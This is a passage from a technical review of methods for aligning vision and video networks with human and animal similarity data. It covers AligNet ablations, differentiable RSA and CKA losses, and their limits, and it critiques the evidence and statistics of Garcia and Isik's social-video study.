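The ViT-B and ViT-L classifiers get roughly two thirds of their gain on coarse triplets without any human judgments. Both started close to chance, so almost any sensible teacher would help. SigLIP ViT-B gets less than a quarter of its coarse gain this way, and DINOv2 gets worse. At class boundaries, most of the improvement in CapPa and SigLIP ViT-B comes from distillation and sampling. Human judgments therefore matter most for arranging broad categories, which is also what the THINGS answers mostly describe.

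With the aligned teacher, embeddings of photographs from the same category moved closer together relative to other pairs, and those from unrelated categories moved apart. With the unaligned teacher, ViT-B's embeddings of photographs from the same category moved farther apart.

The researchers then searched within each ImageNet category for the pairs whose similarity differed most between the two versions of ViT-B, and kept 200 of them. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the two photographs were in meaning, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned version's similarities and at −0.12 with the unaligned version's. All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the aligned version placed closer together. The test favours the aligned version somewhat, because the unaligned one seems to respond more to colour and style, which people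 had been told to ignore.

For one-shot classification, the choice of teacher makes much less difference. Students of the aligned teacher did better than students of the unaligned teacher in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. This advantage was statistically significant but much smaller than AligNet's advantage over the original networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that much of the one-shot improvement comes from the SigLIP teacher and the distillation method. The human judgments add a modest further improvement.

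AligNet's 32 improvements out of 40 are relative to models with no further training, so they don't isolate the effect of the human judgments. The published ablation covers only similarity judgments and one-shot accuracy, so how much the human judgments contributed to the gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A is unknown. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some students beat the teacher on Entity-30, and take this as suggestive evidence that the human judgments matter more there than the teacher does. But cluster-based training could also have helped those students overtake the teacher, which could be checked by testing the unaligned version.

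As with gLocal, the tests don't compare human judgments with other sources of broad structure, such as a standard category tree. Sampling triplets by class label doesn't provide that comparison, because the human-aligned teacher still supplied the probabilities. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* presents AligNet as a way to transfer hierarchical structure without explicit hierarchical training. The loss contains no category tree, but the sampling builds in one level of hierarchy because every triplet has two members of one group and one item from outside it.

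### Limits and later use

Muttenthaler and colleagues list three limits of their approach. AligNet gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, so it ignores context and any relation that involves more than two items. It also learns an average over people, although concepts may differ systematically between individuals and cultures. Finally, human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions, so matching them as closely as possible may not be the best goal for a technical system.

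Relying on a single teacher is another weakness. The teacher labels all ten million triplets, but its accuracy on THINGS is about five percentage points below the best a model could achieve. If it systematically misjudges some kind of object, every student is trained on the same error millions of times, and adding more triplets won't correct the error.

The researchers released their trained networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions. They reduced each network's similarity matrix for 22,248 THINGS photographs to 50 dimensions and used those dimensions to predict human choices and brain activity. Accuracy at predicting human odd-one-out choices was 48.0% for the original networks and 57.9% for the AligNet versions.

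The brain data came from two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. Electrodes recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity on held-out photographs rose from 0.352 to 0.404. AligNet uses no brain recordings, so the improvement extends to a kind of data that was not used in training.

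Mahner and colleagues also measured how consistently each network's dimensions recur across 162 other vision networks, on a scale where 0 is chance. The average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258 after alignment, with increases in eight of the nine networks. They conclude that aligning a network with human behaviour can make its representation more universal.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because the comparison includes no networks trained with the unaligned teacher. Distilling SigLIP might by itself bring a weaker network closer to both the macaque recordings and the other networks. The study also tests the released networks without repeating the training, so it isn't a full replication, and some of its authors work at institutes that took part in AligNet. It does confirm, with a different analysis, that the released networks agree better with people than their original versions do.

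## A differentiable RSA loss

AligNet and the triplet losses before it compare distances only within one triplet at a time. A loss based on representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all the distances in a batch with human distances at once. RSA correlates two similarity matrices, and a correlation varies smoothly with the distances, so the score needs little change beyond negation to serve as a loss.

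### From score to loss

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, train video networks partly on such a loss. One training step goes as follows:

1. Embed a batch of items and compute the distance, 1 − cosine, between every two of them.
2. Look up the human distance for each pair, and drop the pairs that nobody judged.
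3. Standardise both lists of distances by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and average the products, which gives the Pearson correlation $r$.
5. Reverse the sign and backpropagate.

In symbols, for $P$ pairs with standardised model distances $z_p$ and human distances $z_p^H$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RSA}}=-r=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}z_p\,z_p^H$$

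Its slope with respect to a single model distance $d_p$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RSA}}}{\partial d_p}=-\frac{z_p^H-r\,z_p}{P\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model distances. The term $r\,z_p$ is the human distance that a straight-line fit would predict from the model distance. Training therefore lengthens the pairs that people find less similar than the fit predicts, and shortens those they find more similar. The chain rule then carries these slopes back to the embeddings and the backbone's weights.

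The same method works when the target is another network. *Training the Untrainable* (2024) uses cosine distances and Pearson correlation to align two networks with different architectures. Its stated reasons for choosing RSA are that it is differentiable and quick to compute on each batch.

### An example with three items

Suppose people's distances between items a, b and c are 0.2 for ab, 0.8 for ac and 0.9 for bc. The table compares these distances with a model's distances before and after a change to its embeddings.

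| | ab | ac | bc | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | | |
| Model, before | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Model, after | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Model, after, doubled | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Before the change, the slope of the loss is +5.72 for the distance ab and −2.86 for each of ac and bc. Gradient descent therefore shortens ab, which is much longer in the model than in the human judgments, and lengthens the other two.

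Doubling every model distance or adding the same constant to each has no effect on the loss, because standardising removes both changes. This is convenient because human distances usually come from choice probabilities, which have no natural unit in common with a network's cosines. But the loss also does not fix the scale of the geometry. Distances of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06 would also score 0.98, although all three embeddings would point in nearly the same direction. The slopes would be ten times as steep because $\sigma$ would be ten times smaller, and if all the distances were equal, the correlation would be undefined.

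### Pearson in training, Spearman in evaluation

When there are no ties, the Spearman rank correlation equals

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_p(\text{rank}_p-\text{rank}_p^H)^2}{P(P^2-1)}$$

In the example, the model at first ranks ac as the shortest distance and ab as the second shortest, the reverse of the human order. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Shortening ab from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the Pearson correlation from 0.13 to 0.19 but changes no ranks. The Spearman correlation stays at 0.5 until ab is as short as ac, and then it jumps. The gradient of the Spearman correlation is therefore zero almost everywhere, like that of odd-one-out accuracy, so Garcia and Isik train with Pearson and evaluate with Spearman.

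Pearson and Spearman correlations are both unaffected by linear changes of scale. Spearman is also unaffected by any other change that keeps the order, such as squaring all the distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues justify using Spearman for evaluation by its invariance to scale, which doesn't quite distinguish it from Pearson.

Several methods make ranking differentiable. *SoDeep* (2019) first trains a separate network to output the ranks of a list of numbers, then uses that network in place of the ranking step. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) computes "soft ranks" directly. It divides the values by a smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ and finds the point nearest to the result among all weighted averages of the possible rankings. Computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of values, which matters when a batch contains hundreds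 of pairs.

For the model's first set of distances (0.5, 0.4 and 0.6), the method gives these soft ranks:

| $\varepsilon$ | ab | ac | bc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks, and small changes in the distances still don't move them. At $\varepsilon = 1$, each soft rank is the distance plus 1.5, so correlating the soft ranks with the human ranks is a Pearson correlation again, with human ranks in place of human distances. A useful $\varepsilon$ lies between these two values and depends on how widely the distances are spread.

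A rank-based loss would also stop training once the order was right. In the example, the Pearson loss would keep adjusting the model after the change, moving ac closer to bc because these two distances differ by only 0.1 in the human data. Whether that helps depends on how reliable the spacing of the human distances is. It is probably less reliable near the ends of the scale, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1.

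The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation may matter little in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated a comparison of people's brain activity using Spearman instead of Pearson, and the strength of agreement across brain regions correlated at 0.99 between the two versions. However, that study measured existing representations, and training a network could make the two scores differ more.

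### Pairs, batches and missing judgments

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A batch of 24 items has 276 pairs, a batch of 48 has 1,128, and the 1,854 objects of THINGS have about 1.7 million. The distances take little compute. Memory is the main constraint, because backpropagation needs the stored activations of every item in the batch, and video networks store a great many.

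Small batches make the correlation noisy. If pairs were independent, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.05 with the 276 pairs among 24 items and 0.16 with the 28 pairs among eight items. The real errors are larger because each item appears in many pairs, so one odd embedding affects every pair that includes it.

Small batches can also change what the loss measures. Standardising uses the mean and spread of the current batch, so with a batch of only animals the loss rewards the right order among animals, while with a mixed batch it mostly rewards separating animals from everything else. Averaging the correlations from many batches therefore does not give the correlation over the whole matrix.

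The human distances are noisy too. A pair with a single judgment can only have a distance of 0 or 1. With eight judgments, the average in THINGS, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about 0.18. The plain RSA loss weights every pair equally, however many judgments it has. Researchers could weight pairs by their number of judgments, or fill in the matrix with a statistical model fitted to all the answers, as with the 66-dimensional model of THINGS. Dropping unjudged pairs avoids inventing values for them, but the loss then constrains their distances only indirectly, through other pairs that contain the same items.

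### Representational distance learning

Training on a distance matrix is older than the recent work on human judgments. McClure and Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a way for a network to learn from a teacher with a different architecture, and in the future from a brain. Their loss is the mean squared difference between the student's distances $D_{ij}$ and the teacher's distances $T_{ij}$:

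$$E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(D_{ij}-T_{ij})^2$$

The gradient for each pair is proportional to the error in its distance times the difference between the two activation vectors. Gradient descent therefore moves two items straight towards each other if they are too far apart, or directly away from each other if they are too close.

This loss depends on the scale of the distances. In the three-item example, doubling the model's distances after the change raises the squared error from 0.063 to 0.097, although the correlation stays at 0.98. A teacher network of similar design has distances on a comparable scale, so matching them exactly is reasonable. The scale of human judgments is arbitrary, so part of the training would go into matching it. One advantage of the squared error is that it is an average over pairs, so a random sample of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of it.

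McClure and Kriegeskorte used this property to avoid computing every pair, sampling 500 pairs from each batch of 100 images in one experiment and 406 from each batch of 128 in the other. Alongside the usual classification loss, they added the RSA loss at several layers of the student and steadily reduced its weight to zero over training, so the teacher mainly guided the early stages.

In the first experiment, the student learned to classify MNIST's handwritten digits from a teacher trained on 120,000 distorted digits. In the second, the student learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from a teacher trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The table gives the test errors.

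| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 0.63% | 30.68% |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 0.48% | 38.75% |
| Class labels at inner layers too | 0.55% | 29.46% |
| Inner layer first trained to predict the teacher's | 0.56% | 29.37% |
| Representational distance learning | 0.49% | 28.77% |

Distance learning was significantly better than training on labels alone in both experiments, though on MNIST the difference was only 14 of 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, starting from the teacher's weights seriously hurt performance, probably because they were too specialised for ten classes, while the teacher's distances still helped. Distance learning's lead over the other two methods on CIFAR-100 was borderline significant (p = 0.05 and 0.08), and the significance test accounts only for the choice of test images, not for variation between training runs. Still,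 the experiments showed early on that a matrix of distances can carry useful information from one system to another.

### Similarity in the mouse visual cortex

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) took the target from mouse brains. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs and recorded about 8,000 units at a time in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. They showed 100 of the photographs ten times each and the other 5,000 only once, to cover as many images as possible.

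Single-trial neural responses are very noisy. For the repeated images, similarities computed from single trials correlated at only 0.39 with similarities averaged over repeats. The researchers therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's running speed, and its pupil position and size. Similarities between the predicted responses correlated at 0.73 with the averaged similarities. The training target was the matrix of predicted similarities for the 5,000 other images, averaged over eight recording sessions.

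The network to be regularised was a ResNet-18 that learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The total loss was the classification loss plus a constant times

$$\bigl[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{network}})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}})\bigr]^2$$

for pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so mistaking a similarity of 0.9 for 0.8 costs about fourteen times as much as mistaking 0.1 for 0. Because nobody knows which layer of a network corresponds to the mouse's primary visual cortex, the network's similarity was a weighted average over five layers, with weights learned in training. One layer usually ended up with nearly all the weight.

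Li and colleagues chose to match similarities rather than predict each neuron's response from the network with a linear readout. A flexible readout can compensate for many changes in the network's features, so the network could predict the neurons' responses well even if its similarities between images were quite different from theirs.

The regularised network correctly classified about 50% of images with the strongest random noise, compared with about 20% for the same network without regularisation, but it lost a little accuracy on clean images. It was also somewhat harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, measured by the largest change to any pixel and by the overall (Euclidean) size of the change.

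| Similarity target | Largest pixel change | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse matrix | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Layer of a VGG-19 network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse, denoised | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled matrix contains no information about which images the mouse brain treats as similar, yet it gives half or more of the gain on both measures. Much of the robustness to adversarial perturbations therefore seems to come simply from having a second loss. The rest depends on the true pairing of images and similarities. A network trained against the largest-pixel-change attack still withstood perturbations more than eight times as large (0.029).

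Similarities computed from the raw recordings did not give the same protection against random noise. Li and colleagues conclude that a good denoising model is essential, which is plausible given the correlation of 0.39. However, their denoising model was a heavily regularised convolutional network fitted to mouse data, so some of the benefit could come from the smoothness of that network. Fitting the same kind of network to artificial responses would help to separate this effect from that of the mouse data.

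### Brain-in-the-loop supervision

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, used human brain activity instead, and aimed to improve a model's concepts rather than its robustness. Three people viewed 1,200 photographs from 150 categories during functional MRI scans, and another 50 categories were used for testing. The recordings came from higher visual areas, which respond to objects, faces and places.

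An RSA loss correlates two matrices whose items are already matched, so item 7 in the network's matrix is item 7 in the human one. Chen and colleagues alternate between matching the items and training on the matches. They first match image embeddings to brain embeddings with optimal transport, a method for moving one set of points onto another as efficiently as possible. Training then reduces the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares distances between points in one space with distances between their matched partners in the other. The brain embeddings come from an encoder that trains at the same time, so the target changes during training, whereas the human matrix in an RSA loss stays fixed.

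For CLIP-base, agreement with human odd-one-out choices on THINGS rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, although the training used no similarity judgments. Linear transforms fitted to those judgments bring CLIP networks to about 60%. Accuracy at telling living from non-living things after one example of each rose by 20.5% on average. In 31 tests of whether a network can assign unfamiliar categories to a broader one, such as "non-animal", performance rose by 11.5% for CLIP-base, 13.6% for SimCLR and 9.1% for DINOv2. Results were similar for each of the three people's scans.

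These gains are hard to attribute to the brain data alone. The method treats an image and a scan as a matching pair when their category labels agree, and it trains on more than 200,000 images from the 150 categories. The training therefore uses label information as well as scans, while the main comparisons are with networks that had neither. A network trained on shuffled scans would be a better baseline, similar to the shuffled matrix in the mouse study.

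### What goes wrong when a score is the target

Gradient descent raises a score through whichever changes raise it fastest, and these need not be the changes researchers had in mind. Most of the evidence concerns centered kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA. For embeddings in the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, with each column centred on zero, linear CKA is the cosine between their two tables of dot products:

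$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}$$

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, optimised several such scores directly. For each of five sets of monkey brain recordings, they started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its similarity to the recordings was close to the maximum of 1. During the optimisation, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the monkey's task variables from the artificial data.

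In one of them, monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1, a classifier identified which of the two the monkey was supposed to judge less accurately than it did from the real recordings. Plain linear regression, another common score, had the same problem. What counted as a good score also varied between datasets. For angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of points to match the other as closely as possible, a score of about 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8.

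The explanation lies in the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Optimisation reproduced the largest component first under every score, but CKA reached high values long before the smaller ones appeared. Cloos and colleagues derived approximately what happens when noise of equal variance replaces component $k$. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, then

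$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

where NBS, the normalized Bures similarity, is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance. Suppose the data have two components with variances 9 and 1, and noise replaces the smaller one. CKA falls only to 81/82, or 0.99, while NBS falls to 0.90 and the angular Procrustes score to 0.71. Someone watching CKA would hardly notice that a whole dimension had vanished.

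Cloos and colleagues did not test RSA with cosine distances, which treat every embedding as having the same length and so behave somewhat differently. The same concern probably still applies. A network could gain most of the available correlation by separating animals from tools, while the order among animals stayed wrong or got worse. The RSA loss has no equivalent of gLocal's local term to prevent this.

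A score can also change without any change in what a network does. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) inserted a linear layer in the middle of a trained network and trained it to lower the CKA between the layer's input and output while keeping the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. For comparison, the average CKA between different networks joined by such a layer was 0.92 for one architecture and 0.88 for another. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which moving a single item far enough away brings the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, while the classes remain just as easy to separate. Cosine distances limit this problem because they can't exceed 2.

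In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used CKA to make the members of an ensemble learn different features. For image classifiers, the combined features worked substantially better on unfamiliar data than those of ordinary ensembles, but for language models, no version of the CKA objective beat an ordinary ensemble. The effect of optimising a similarity score on one kind of network therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

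### Similarity scores and decodable information

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out what a high score does guarantee. They consider a linear readout, a weighted sum of an embedding's entries that tries to reproduce some target value for every item. The targets form a vector $z$. With a simple penalty on large weights, the best readout from $X$ produces predictions proportional to $XX^\top z$, and the best readout from $Y$ produces predictions proportional to $YY^\top z$. The agreement between the two is therefore proportional to

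$$z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$$

The agreement between the best readouts from two representations, averaged over random targets that are uncorrelated across items, is $\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$, the numerator of linear CKA. Linear CKA is this average scaled to a maximum of 1.

The average runs over every possible way of assigning values to the items, most of which are meaningless. A user cares about a few targets, such as whether a picture shows a bird, and two representations can agree well on average but badly on one of these. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst cases, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the two tables of dot products.

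Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee. If it is small after suitable scaling, the average difference between the readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only when the two tables differ along few dimensions. When small differences are spread over many dimensions, the readouts can agree well on average even though the Procrustes distance is large. This fits the experiments of Cloos and colleagues, in which a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not vice versa.

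The theory covers linear regression on a fixed set of items, not classifiers or new items. It also assumes that both sides of the comparison have embeddings, but human judgments provide only a matrix, so it applies to an RSA loss on human data only by analogy. It still gives a practical reason to track linear-probe accuracy and whether nearest neighbours are preserved during training, because a rising correlation does not guarantee either.

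## Combining the two losses in video models

Garcia and Isik's method, behavioral geometric supervision, combines the RSA loss with the margin loss on single triplets. They apply it to networks that process video. Similarity between clips can depend on what people do over time, which no single frame shows. They trained one network in the first version of the study, which appeared in October 2025, and five in the 2026 revision, which also adds several controls.

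### Judgments of social clips

The 250 clips come from Moments in Time, a collection of short labelled videos. Each clip lasts three seconds and shows two people in an everyday interaction. Crying is the most common category, with 21 clips, followed by laughing, drumming and brushing, with 18 each.

Garcia and Isik collected 49,484 odd-one-out answers from 245 people (mean age 19.5) recruited through a US university's research platform. They told participants to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. Participants in the THINGS study got no such instruction, so the two datasets measure somewhat different things. In Garcia and Isik's data, two clips filmed in similar kitchens should end up far apart if they show different activities.

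The 250 clips form 31,125 pairs, and the researchers wanted every pair to appear in at least one triplet. A triplet contains three pairs, so this takes at least 10,375 triplets. Finding the smallest possible set is computationally intractable, so they used a greedy algorithm. At each step it draws 10,000 random triplets and keeps the one with the most pairs not yet covered. The final set had 10,780 triplets, 4% above the minimum, including a few added to fill the last participant's session. With 220 trials per person, 49 people could answer the whole set, and five times as many took part.

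The researchers trained on 200 clips and held out the other 50 for testing. The training set has 24,096 triplets and the test set has 368. The other half of the answers presumably mixed clips from both groups, so neither set could use them. This split is strict, since no test clip appears in any training triplet, but it leaves very little test data. The split also removes the guarantee that every pair appears, because most triplets with two test clips have a training clip as the third. The test matrix therefore covers only 637 of its 1,225 pairs.

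Human similarity here is the share of a pair's triplets in which people kept the two clips together. The 368 test triplets contain 1,104 pairs, counting repeats, or about 1.7 judgments per covered pair, compared with 3.6 in the training set. Many entries in the test matrix therefore come from a single judgment.

### The ceiling of 0.213

The main score is the squared Spearman correlation between a network's distances and the human ones, which the study calls explained variance, or $R^2$. To estimate a noise ceiling, Garcia and Isik took the pairs with at least two judgments, split each pair's votes at random into two halves and correlated the halves across pairs. They averaged this over 1,000 splits. Half the votes give a noisier matrix than all of them, so they then applied the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the correlation $r$ between two full-sized sets of votes from the correlation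 $r_h$ between halves:

$$r=\frac{2r_h}{1+r_h}$$

The corrected correlation is about 0.46, and its square is the ceiling of 0.213.

This is a good estimate of how well a second, equally large set of human answers would predict the first, but a model could score higher because its predictions don't have the second set's sampling noise. In the standard theory of measurement error, a perfect model's squared correlation with a noisy measurement equals the corrected correlation itself, so the limit would be nearer 0.46 than 0.213. The true limit is probably somewhat lower than 0.46, because the test scores can also include pairs with a single judgment, which the ceiling calculation leaves out.

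The best trained network reaches 0.172, or 81% of the published ceiling, so it predicts people's answers almost as well as another small sample of people would. The percentage doesn't measure how fully the network captures the way people organise these clips.

### Captions as a baseline

Language models were the benchmark in this study. In earlier work, 150 people wrote one-sentence descriptions of the clips, about six per clip. They were told to describe the actions and interactions of the people in the video, which is close to what participants in the similarity task were told to focus on. The researchers joined each clip's captions and turned them into an embedding with a sentence encoder, a language model that represents a text as one vector.

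Garcia and Isik compared 22 sentence encoders with 14 vision networks and two models that take both images and text. For each model, they chose the layer that best matched human similarity judgments on the training clips, then scored that layer on the test clips. A multilingual version of the sentence encoder MPNet scored highest, with an explained variance of 0.134. They conclude that captions contain some information about social scenes that pretrained vision networks don't capture.

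Language outperforms vision here only if the comparison uses the best of 22 sentence encoders. The second-best scored 0.122, below the image-text network CLIP (0.127) and Qwen3-VL (0.128), which received both frames and captions. V-JEPA 2 (0.087) and V-JEPA 2.1 (0.058), which were trained to predict missing parts of a video, did clearly worse. That is more surprising, since V-JEPA 2 learned from about a million hours of video.

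### The hybrid loss

The total loss at training step $t$ is

$$L=0.7\,L_{\text{triplet}}+I(t)\,\beta(t)\,L_{\text{RSA}}$$

$I(t)$ is 1 at six evenly spaced steps in each epoch, or round of training, and 0 at all others. The weight $\beta$ rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over the 50 epochs, so that the network first learns the individual answers and then adjusts the overall arrangement. Training works as follows:

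1. At every step, compute the margin loss on a small batch of human answers, with 1 − cosine as the distance and a margin of 0.2.
2. At the six RSA steps, also draw 24 training clips and choose six of them to carry gradients.
3. Compute the RSA loss on the pairs that include at least one of the six, multiply it by $\beta$ and add it to the total.
4. Update the LoRA matrices, which have rank 16 and make up less than 2% of the network's parameters.

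The 24 clips form 276 pairs, but gradients flow through only six of the clips. Those six form 15 pairs with each other and 108 with the remaining 18, so 123 pairs affect the training. Using the other 18 clips as fixed reference points saves a great deal of memory.

The human matrix in the RSA term comes from the same 24,096 answers as the triplets. Each entry records how often people kept two clips together, whereas the margin loss pushes towards the same gap whether a majority is narrow or overwhelming. This difference is a reasonable argument for expecting the combination to beat the margin loss alone.

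Garcia and Isik describe the triplet term as local and the RSA term as global, and compare their method to gLocal. The comparison is a little misleading, because in gLocal the loss on human triplets is the global term. Most triplets of social clips compare unrelated activities, much as random THINGS triplets compare unrelated objects. They also write that the triplet term preserves fine distinctions from the original network, but neither term uses the original embeddings. LoRA protects those distinctions instead, by limiting how far the network can change.

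### Scores on unseen clips

The researchers applied the method to networks with very different pretraining. TimeSformer learned to label actions, and VideoMAE learned to fill in hidden parts of a video. CLIP handles only still images, so they averaged its embeddings over seven frames. The table gives the scores on the 50 test clips before and after training.

| Network | Explained variance | Odd-one-out accuracy |
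|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 → 0.172 | 60.05% → 71.67% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 → 0.165 | 63.85% → 70.65% |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 → 0.162 | 63.59% → 74.46% |
| CLIP | 0.127 → 0.156 | 69.38% → 67.84% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 → 0.124 | 66.75% → 64.56% |
| *MPNet on captions* | *0.134* | *70.38%* |

Explained variance rose for every network. V-JEPA 2.1's score nearly tripled, but this exaggerates the improvement because the score is a squared correlation, and the correlation itself rose from 0.24 to 0.41. VideoMAE started level with V-JEPA 2 but gained less than half as much. Four of the five networks overtook MPNet, all but VideoMAE, so the method doesn't close the gap to captions for every backbone.

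Results for odd-one-out accuracy were more mixed. It rose by 7 to 12 points for the two V-JEPA networks and TimeSformer but fell by 1.5 points for CLIP and 2.2 for VideoMAE. With only 368 test triplets, those drops are about six and eight answers, and an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 2.4 points. The drops therefore aren't good evidence that the training did harm, though they aren't evidence of improvement either. The conference abstract *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2026) names CLIP, VideoMAE and TimeSformer as examples and reports better odd-one-out accuracy on unseen videos, but only TimeSformer improved among these three.

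One score can rise while the other falls, even though both come from the same 368 answers. The training favours explained variance because the RSA term optimises nearly the same quantity, and because the researchers kept the version of each network with the highest explained variance on a held-out fifth of the training judgments.

### Does the RSA term help?

To find out what each loss contributes, the researchers trained V-JEPA 2.1 and TimeSformer on each one separately. The hybrid also gets more supervision, which could explain any advantage it has, because its six RSA steps add 738 pairwise constraints per epoch to the 12,240 from triplets. To control for this in TimeSformer, they replaced the RSA term with 738 extra triplet constraints. The triplet-only V-JEPA run already included the extra constraints.

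| Training | V-JEPA 2.1, variance | V-JEPA 2.1, accuracy | TimeSformer, variance | TimeSformer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 63.85% | 0.102 | 63.59% |
| RSA only | 0.131 | 65.48% | 0.121 | 63.86% |
| Triplets only, 12,240 constraints | – | – | 0.146 | 70.65% |
| Triplets only, 12,978 constraints | 0.158 | 69.29% | 0.157 | 66.58% |
| Hybrid | 0.165 | 70.65% | 0.162 | 74.46% |

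The hybrid has the best score in every column. Garcia and Isik conclude that the RSA term contributes global information that extra triplets can't supply, but the evidence for this is weak. With equal budgets, the hybrid leads by only 0.007 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.005 for TimeSformer. A bootstrap, which recomputes a score many times on resampled test data, gives an interval much wider than either lead. Even if the 637 test pairs were independent, a 95% interval around 0.165 would run from about 0.11 to 0.22. Comparing two networks on the same pairs is more precise than this interval suggests, but each clip appears in many pairs, which increases the uncertainty.

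The budget control also gives some idea of how much the scores vary. Adding 6% more triplet constraints to TimeSformer's training raised its explained variance by 0.011 and lowered its accuracy by four points, or 15 test triplets. Much of this change is probably chance, because so small an addition is unlikely to have made the network better on one measure and worse on the other. The 0.011 increase is larger than the hybrid's lead in explained variance.

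The best evidence for the hybrid comes from TimeSformer, where the hybrid version got 29 more odd-one-out test triplets right than the budget-matched version. That difference is too large to attribute to the choice of test triplets alone, but for V-JEPA 2.1 the hybrid led by only five triplets. Repeating each training run several times would show whether the difference for TimeSformer is real.

The RSA loss on its own came last among the versions trained on human answers, even though it optimises almost exactly what the test measures. One likely reason is noise, since each RSA step uses 24 clips and a typical human distance is based on three or four answers. The loss might do better with a denser set of judgments. On present evidence, training on the margin loss alone would give over 90% of the hybrid's gain in explained variance, with a simpler method.

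### Training on captions instead of people

Training on human judgments may teach the network only what is in the captions. To test this, the researchers trained V-JEPA 2.1 with MPNet embeddings of the captions in place of the human judgments. They used the embeddings to determine the odd one out in each triplet and to compute the distances for the RSA term, and kept everything else the same.

This network reached an explained variance of 0.123, compared with 0.165 for the one trained on human answers and 0.134 for MPNet itself. Copying this caption space isn't enough to match training on human answers, since even a perfect copy would score only 0.134. Garcia and Isik say that the result rules out caption transfer as the explanation for the gain, but training on captions still produced about 60% of it without any similarity judgments. Training on human answers also has an advantage unrelated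 to vision, because the training and test answers come from the same pool of participants following the same instruction.

A second analysis measures how much the video network, TimeSformer, and MPNet overlap in explaining the human distances. The researchers predicted these distances by regression from both models' distances together, then left out one model at a time. The resulting drop in explained variance is the variance that only the omitted model explains. Before training, TimeSformer explained little that MPNet did not. After training, the shared variance and TimeSformer's own contribution grew while MPNet's own contribution shrank, so the trained network explained much of what only the captions had explained before.

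MPNet didn't extract the added information from about six sentences per clip, but longer descriptions might contain it, or a better language model might extract it. The addition therefore isn't necessarily visual information that language can't express.

### Probes for social attributes

Other people had already rated the same 250 clips on five attributes: how intimate the interaction is, how positive it is (valence), how energetic it is (arousal), how unequal the power between the two people is (dominance), and whether they are communicating. Garcia and Isik tested how well a linear probe could predict these ratings, which were not used in the similarity training.

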